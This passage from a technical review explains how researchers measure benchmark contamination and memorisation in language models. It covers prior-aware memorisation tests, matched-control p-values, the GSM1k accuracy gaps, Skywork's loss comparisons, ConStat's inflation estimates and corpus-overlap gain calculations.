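Suppose two models both complete "Express your answer" with the five tokens "as a common fraction." and give each token a probability of 0.95. One was trained mainly on general web text and the other mainly on competition mathematics, where the phrase is common. For simplicity, m is 0.01 and n is 100 for both.

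| | General web model | Competition maths model |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gram match | Yes | Yes |
| Perplexity | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| P(s\|p) | 0.774 | 0.774 |
| P(s), from random prefixes | 0.0005 | 0.02 |
| P(s\|p) / P(s) | 1,548 | 39 |
| Passes both conditions | Yes | No |

The two usual scores cannot separate these models, because each gives the same result for both. The prior-aware test treats the ending as specific to the prefix in the web model and as a stock phrase in the maths model. (Failing the test doesn't clear the maths model, which may have learned the phrase partly from the benchmark.)

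Tiwari and colleagues applied the test to training text from the largest LLaMA and OPT models they studied. Between 55% and 90% of the passages that earlier definitions would call memorised failed the test, with the highest share among four-token names of people, places and organisations. The ending "Saginaw Bay" had a ratio of 2.9, while a line of computer code about a "South Atlantic Sea Zone" had a ratio of 4,052. They also retrained a small model without each of 50 passages to measure how much its predictions depended on them. The ratio correlated with this dependence at 0.71, which is good support for the ratio but leaves room for many errors on individual passages.

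The prior-aware test removes phrases that are common everywhere, but not endings that follow from the question, which is a weakness on mathematics benchmarks. For example, the number 10 is very probable after "12 × 50 / 60 =" and rare after random text, so it meets both of the test's conditions even if the model calculated it. Endings that follow from the question caused most of the flags in Anand's study. Comparing the model with other models on the same item handles these endings better.

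The threshold n also doesn't guarantee any particular false-alarm rate, and the test requires prefixes that resemble the training data. Tiwari and colleagues therefore limit their large experiments to base models and leave instruction-tuned ones for later work.

### Matched baselines

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, set the false-alarm rate in advance. They score a set of controls that match the suspected text in source, format and length, then compare each suspected passage with them. For N controls,

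p-value = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

If the passage is unseen and the controls match it well, a p-value of 1% or less occurs at most 1% of the time. The formula also means that a small control set cannot produce a very low p-value. With 60 controls, such as Anand's AIME problems, the minimum is 1/61, or 1.6%.

They tested the method on OLMo 2 32B with 5,000 passages from Wikipedia articles in its training data and 5,000 from articles dated after its cutoff. Under greedy decoding, the model reproduced 7.54% of the 10-token continuations from the training articles. The false-alarm rate, measured on the later articles, was 1.84%, so predictability could account for about a quarter of the apparent recall. For 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. The 5-gram score uses 5-token runs, so a larger share of its matches is probably ordinary prediction.

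Longer runs produce fewer matches but better evidence. Cooper and colleagues also scored passages by probability, using a threshold with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. The share of training passages above the threshold, minus the false-alarm rate, was 2.64% for runs of 50 tokens and 1.06% for runs of 10.

The probability threshold for counting a passage as memorised can be extremely low for long passages of original prose. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on novels and other books in its training data and on later books by the same authors. Once they had removed quotations from older works, no 50-token passage in the later books had a probability above a limit of between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. Probabilities can reveal memorisation that almost never appears in generated text. With that limit as the threshold, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the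 book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts.

Those limits correspond to perplexities of about 2.6 to 3.5. In a novel, a 50-token passage with lower perplexity than that would be evidence of memorisation. Mistral-7B averages about 2.5 on MATH solutions, although there is little other sign that it was exposed to them. Because normal perplexity depends on the kind of text, the controls have to be the same kind of text as the material being tested.

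The prompt has to match as well. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) placed relevant or irrelevant documents before 50,000 prefixes and measured the probability of the next 32 tokens. Passages well above their memorisation threshold stayed above it, but many near it crossed it. Longer prefixes made the results more stable. Two evaluators who use different instructions or example questions could therefore count different numbers of memorised items in the same model.

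Even if a model completes a long passage exactly, that does not prove the passage was in its training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token passages whose second half the models could complete from the first. They then removed every exact copy of those passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch, which still completed up to 40% of the passages. When they also removed any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, the new models completed about 1%.

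Most of the surviving texts had near-copies in the data, and others followed simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the exact-copy experiment with OLMo-2-1B and 1,000 memorised passages and found that software licences and other boilerplate were especially common among the texts the model could complete.

Cooper and colleagues object that a model trained on a near-copy has effectively seen the text, so the 40% figure does not make completion unreliable evidence of memorisation. Their view fits the definition of benchmark contamination, which includes altered copies, so a completion that comes from such a copy is a correct detection. Completions that come from counting or another simple pattern are false alarms, and testing the model on unseen controls with the same patterns would reveal them.

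## Comparing both scores with performance on fresh questions

Researchers can measure how much contamination inflates a model's accuracy by writing new questions that match the benchmark in kind and difficulty, then subtracting the model's accuracy on them from its accuracy on the benchmark. A model that answers 60% of the benchmark and 52% of the new questions correctly has a gap of 8 percentage points. If the new questions were harder, even an uncontaminated model would have a gap. After measuring the gap for many models, researchers can check whether a high n-gram accuracy or a low perplexity goes with a large gap.

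### GSM1k

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced such a set for GSM8K, called GSM1k. Annotators hired by the data company Scale AI read three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones with the same number of steps, without using language models. Other annotators then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded the problem if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed every check. The researchers then removed 170 so that the answers were about as large as GSM8K's, leaving 1,205.

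They tested in several ways how closely GSM1k matched GSM8K. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, 14 other people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. Two language models trained on data from before GSM8K's release did about equally well on both sets.

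The table shows the performance gap between GSM8K's test split and GSM1k for some of the 63 models. The standard prompt includes five solved problems from GSM8K's training split. The alternative prompt uses other examples and a slightly different answer format.

| Model | GSM8K accuracy, standard prompt | Gap, standard prompt | Gap, alternative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 8.0 points | 5.8 points |
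| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6% | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 50.2% | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| Phi-1.5 | 32.4% | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.1% | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | 18.7% | −3.1 | 6.4 |

For a model near 50% accuracy, the gap has a standard error of about 2 points. Phi-2's gap under the standard prompt is therefore hard to explain by chance, but Mistral-7B's could easily be due to chance. The gap also depends on the prompt. With the alternative prompt, DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL's gap changes sign, and its accuracy on GSM8K rises from 18.7% to 76.0%, probably because the scoring program could not extract many of its answers under the standard prompt. Even the models with the largest gaps solved many new problems. Phi-2 solved just over half of GSM1k, so memorised answers cannot account for most of its score.

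### Likelihood and the accuracy gap

To see whether exposure explains the gaps, Zhang and colleagues calculated how probable each model finds the GSM8K test set:

(1/c) × Σ log p(xᵢ | all text before xᵢ)

where c is the number of characters. This is the logarithm of perplexity with the sign reversed, averaged over characters instead of tokens. The rank correlation with the gap was 0.36, with a p-value of 0.03. (The abstract prints 0.36 as the square of the correlation, which would make the correlation itself 0.6. The main text is more likely to be right, because with 0.6 the p-value would be that high only if there were about 13 models.) The likelihood ranking accounts for about 13% of the variation in the gap ranking.

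Each extra point of gap was associated with an increase of 0.012 in log-likelihood per character. At four characters per token, that is about 0.05 nats per token, or about 5% lower perplexity. Models of different sizes often differ in perplexity by much more than this for reasons unrelated to leaked questions.

Several models break the pattern:

- Mixtral-8x22B has the lowest likelihood of all the models and its instruction-tuned version has the highest, yet their gaps are similar, at 2.0 and 2.6 points. It is odd for such a capable base model to come last, and a fault in the measurement is possible.
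- Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL has one of the largest gaps but a fairly low likelihood. Its developers used a reward model that grades each step of a solution. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this reward model passed on information about correct GSM8K reasoning even if the problems themselves were never in the training data.
- The Llemma models, trained on mathematical text, have high likelihoods and almost no gap. Their developers published the training data and found a very small number of GSM8K examples in it.

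The correlation is weak partly because the gaps are noisy. Across the 63 models, the gaps have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, and sampling error alone would produce about 1.6. Roughly 40% of their variance could be chance, which no contamination score could predict. The likelihood also isn't corrected for ability, whether by a paraphrase or another control. Strong models tend to have both a high likelihood and a small gap, which weakens the correlation.

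### Exact matches and the accuracy gap

Zhang and colleagues did not compute n-gram accuracy, but Xu and colleagues scored some of the same models. Phi-2 would not have stood out on either of their scores. On GSM8K's test split, Phi-2's relative drop from the original wording to the paraphrase is 3.5% in 5-gram accuracy and about zero in perplexity. Mistral-7B, whose gap is less than half of Phi-2's, has larger drops of 5.25% and 0.9%.

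The train-test difference is less suitable for this comparison because training on the training split should raise scores on both GSM1k and the GSM8K test.

More recent comparisons of n-gram accuracy with an accuracy gap are hard to find. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* is a partial substitute. It hid one wrong option in each of 513 MMLU questions and counted how often a model reproduced it exactly. On another 100 questions, it measured how accuracy changed when GPT-4o reworded them.

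| Model | Hidden option reproduced exactly | Change in accuracy after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 21.4% | −13.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19.9% | −10.4 |
| GPT-4o | 15.6% | +8.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.0% | −6.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.1% | −13.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0% | +4.1 |

The rank correlation between exact recall and loss of accuracy is only 0.2, and six models are too few to establish a relationship. DeepSeek-R1's row is also doubtful. The paper interprets R1's zero as a special kind of memorisation, but the model answered just 29.2% of the original questions correctly, which is close to guessing. For a model as strong as R1, a simpler explanation is that its answers were not read properly. Without R1, the correlation is about −0.1.

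Reworded questions are a weaker control than new ones. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) found that two models with 7 billion parameters scored 6 to 10 points lower on paraphrased ARC questions, even though the answer options stayed the same. Some of the paraphrases changed the question's meaning, and the experiment included no contamination score to help separate memorised wording from sensitivity to phrasing.

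### Loss on newly written problems

Fresh questions also make it possible to check perplexity without rewording the benchmark. *Skywork* (2023), the technical report on a Chinese-English language model, compared the average loss of 14 models on GSM8K's training split, its test split, and similar new problems written by GPT-4. A model trained on none of them should have about the same loss on all three. A lower loss on the training split suggests exposure to that split, and a lower loss on the test split than on the new problems suggests that the test split leaked into the training data.

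| Model | Training split | Test split | New problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-13B | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.33 |
| Skywork-13B | 0.97 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 0.72 | 1.09 | 1.12 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| Qwen-14B | 0.42 | 1.03 | 1.14 |
| Aquila2-34B | 0.39 | 0.78 | 1.29 |

Aquila2-34B, whose developers accidentally trained it on the GSM8K test set, has a loss 0.51 nats lower on the test split than on the new problems. Most of the models with similar losses on both GSM8K splits have slightly lower loss on the new problems than on the test split. Qwen-14B's loss is 0.11 nats lower on the test split than on the new problems, but this gap is harder to interpret because it could be a side effect of training on the training split.

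For Aquila2-34B, the results agree well with those of Xu and colleagues. Its perplexity is 1.50 on the training solutions, 2.04 on the test solutions and 3.01 on the paraphrased test, which correspond to losses of 0.41, 0.71 and 1.10 nats. The leak therefore produces a gap of 0.39 nats between the test and its paraphrases, and 0.51 between the test and new problems. The paraphrases may keep some of the text the model has memorised, which would make the first gap smaller, though the Skywork losses cover the questions as well as the solutions.

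That difference in coverage may help explain why Qwen-7B ranks first by 5-gram accuracy and seventh by perplexity. Its training-split loss is 0.76 nats on the solutions alone but 0.64 when the questions are included. If the two calculations are otherwise comparable, Qwen-7B predicts the questions better than the solutions.

### Contamination defined by its effect

Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, define contamination by inflated performance instead of by what the training data contained. Their test allows the new questions to be easier or harder than the old ones. They first run a group of reference models on both sets and match the scores by rank, so that the tenth-best score on one set corresponds to the tenth-best on the other. A smooth curve H through these pairs gives the benchmark score to expect from a model with a given score on the new set. The estimated inflation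 is

δ = score on benchmark − H(score on new set)

This δ is unrelated to the relative drop. In the example, a model scores 60% on the new set, which corresponds to an expected 37% on the benchmark. It actually scores 72% there, so the inflation is 35 points. The p-value comes from repeating the calculation on random resamples of the questions and reference models.

Researchers use three kinds of comparison set. Poor results on reworded items suggest that the model depends on the exact wording. Poor results on new items of the same kind suggest that it learned particular problems, and poor results on another benchmark for the same task suggest that its skill is narrow.

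Dekoninck and colleagues tested ConStat on 61 models that they had trained on benchmark items, and compared it with four older tests based on token probabilities. The older tests detected 35 to 39 of the 46 models trained on the original wording, but only 4 to 7 of the 15 trained on rephrased items (counts calculated from the reported percentages). The simplest, which uses only the loss, detected 36 and 5 respectively. ConStat, which was given new items for comparison, detected 60 of the 61. The older tests also had the advantage of thresholds tuned on benchmark items known to be clean, which an outside evaluator would not have. Because all 61 models were contaminated, the results do not show how often any of the tests would flag a clean model.

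This is another reason to doubt that perplexity reliably detects altered copies. Accuracy on new questions is a better guide to whether such copies inflated the benchmark score, but it doesn't show which text was responsible.

For released models, the method's estimates differ from the GSM1k gaps. It estimates that Mistral-7B's GSM8K accuracy is inflated by 8.25 points, with a lower limit of 4.5, compared with a GSM1k gap of 2.7. For Phi-2, it finds no significant inflation relative to new items, although the GSM1k gap is 6.3. Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that slight differences between GSM8K and GSM1k could explain some of the GSM1k gaps. Their own new items have a similar weakness, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote them. If such text is easier for the Phi models, as GPT-3.5's paraphrases were for Phi-1.5, this would hide inflation.

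Phi-2's estimated inflation depends heavily on the comparison set. It is 39.5 points when the comparison is another benchmark, MathQA, but much of that may come from a difference in format. The models had to answer MathQA's multiple-choice questions with a single token, while GSM8K let them write out their reasoning.

Benchmark accuracy can be inflated without any leaked text. Three of the highest-ranked 7-billion-parameter models on a public leaderboard in May 2024 had estimated inflation of about 7 points on GSM8K. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that selection was the cause, because thousands of models competed and developers often chose settings by their benchmark scores. Choosing the highest scorer from many models favors one that did well partly by chance, which inflates its accuracy. This does not teach the model the test's wording, so neither n-gram accuracy nor perplexity should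 change.

### Practice on the task

Practice on a type of task can raise accuracy on both the benchmark and fresh questions. If both rise from 40% to 60%, the gap stays at zero, but the model overtakes others that have had less practice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that one model family's apparent superiority over another may come from differences in practice. Once they adjusted for practice, newer models no longer outperformed older ones with the same training compute on MMLU or GSM8K.

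*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar result for reasoning models. Fine-tuned versions outperformed their base models by 27% on average in standard tests. The lead almost disappeared after the researchers used reinforcement learning at test time to make the models equally familiar with the task. Some models, including the R1-Distill series, kept an advantage, so familiarity does not explain every improvement.

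A small amount of training data can have a large effect. Skywork's developers trained an early version of their model on 1 billion tokens of science and mathematics material, equal to 0.2% of its earlier training data. Its GSM8K accuracy rose from 6.9% to 40.7%. Its loss on ordinary English web text also rose, from 1.86 to 2.09, so the model had become more specialised. The finished Skywork-13B has nearly equal losses on GSM8K's training and test splits and on new problems, so there is no sign that it memorised particular items.

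Practice of this kind could lower perplexity on a benchmark without changing verbatim recall. This is an inference, because these studies compare accuracy, not the two contamination scores. The invented figures below show how this could happen.

| | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct token where it ranks first (70% of tokens) | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Probability of the correct token where another ranks first (30%) | 0.1 | 0.2 |
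| Perplexity | 2.33 | 1.74 |
| 5-gram accuracy, if misses are independent | 17% | 17% |

The model now assigns higher probability to the right tokens, but its top predictions are all unchanged. This is most likely when the training data covers the same skills as the benchmark in different wording and a different format. Training on data in the benchmark's own format can also raise n-gram accuracy without any verbatim recall, as it did on held-out GSM8K items when Xu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B.

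### Estimating the benefit from the training corpus

Researchers who have the training corpus can estimate inflation without writing new questions. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, flagged benchmark questions whose text overlaps with the corpus and calculated

estimated gain = accuracy on all questions − accuracy on unflagged questions

The estimated gain from leaked questions depends on the rule used to flag overlap, even when the model and the leak are the same. Suppose a model has seen 200 of 1,000 questions and answers 80% of those correctly, but only 42.5% of the others, for an overall accuracy of 50%. If a rule flags exactly the 200 leaked questions, the estimated gain is overall accuracy minus accuracy on the other 800, or 7.5 points. Another rule flags 500 questions because they contain stock phrases, and only 100 of those were leaked.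 Accuracy on the remaining 500 is 50%, the same as overall accuracy, so the estimated gain is zero.

Singh and colleagues compared four measures on 13 benchmarks, using four Llama 1 models and three Pythia models. Three add up all the matching stretches in a question, even if they come from unrelated documents, while the fourth counts only the longest. Using the fourth measure, they found a significant gain in 54 of the 91 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 33 to 37 using the others. It was the only measure that showed any significant gains on GSM8K, MATH and MBPP. Word problems contain many ordinary phrases, such as "a mosaic with chips of", that occur in the corpus even when the problem hasn't leaked.

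By the best measures, the largest Llama model gained an estimated 18 points on HumanEval and 25 on Big Bench Hard, a set of difficult BIG-Bench tasks. These may be overestimates. Singh and colleagues chose the cutoff for each model and benchmark that gave the most statistically significant gain, so some of the gain may be noise. The flagged questions may also be easier regardless of contamination, since common facts appear more often on the web.

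On the three benchmarks where only the longest match worked, Llama models showed gains but Pythia models did not, although Pythia's corpus also contained overlapping text. Zhang and colleagues found that Pythia-12B solves only 3.6% of GSM8K. A model that weak may be unable to turn exposure to benchmark text into correct answers, even if the exposure lowers its perplexity.

The same name can also refer to a different calculation. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* reports estimated gains of 3.0 to 5.4 points on MMLU and credits the method to Singh and colleagues. But it multiplies accuracy by the share of flagged questions and a fixed factor of 0.4 instead of comparing flagged with unflagged questions, so its figures would be positive even if the leak had no effect.

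### When the gap is zero

An average can hide errors in both directions. Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, show this for methods that try to remove the effect of contamination while a model generates answers. They trained Llama-2-7B on 660 of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, and its accuracy differed from a clean version's by 31.9 points. One method, LNE-blocking, reduced this gap to 2.4 points and seemed almost perfect.

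They then sampled 50 answers to every question to estimate each model's chance of solving it. LNE-blocking had left some questions too easy for the contaminated model and made others too hard. Averaged over all questions, the chances that were too high added 10.4 points and those that were too low removed 8.4. These errors mostly cancel in the average score, which is off by only about 2 points, but the average error per question is 18.8 points. Sampling noise explains only a small part of this, since two batches of answers from the same clean model differed by 4.1 points per question.

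Hou and colleagues also group questions by how often the clean model solves them and give each group equal weight. Without equal weighting, a method that made the model fail every question would look good, because the clean model rarely solves most of them. On this measure, LNE-blocking's error is 29.3 points, barely better than the 32.6 points without any intervention. When the leaked questions had been reworded, LNE-blocking left all three models in the study further from their clean versions than no intervention would have.

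The accuracy gap between GSM8K and GSM1k is also an average. If GSM1k is 2 points easier, a model whose GSM8K accuracy is inflated by 2 points will have no gap. Evaluators cannot check for this question by question, because the two sets contain different questions and an uncontaminated version of a released model is seldom available.

A strong model may also have seen the test and gained little from it, because it could already solve nearly every problem. Zhang and colleagues favour this explanation for the leading models of 2024, which had almost no gap. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of inflation, and they think the company is unlikely to have kept GSM8K out of the training data for that model alone. This evidence is indirect, since Mistral AI has not published its training data.
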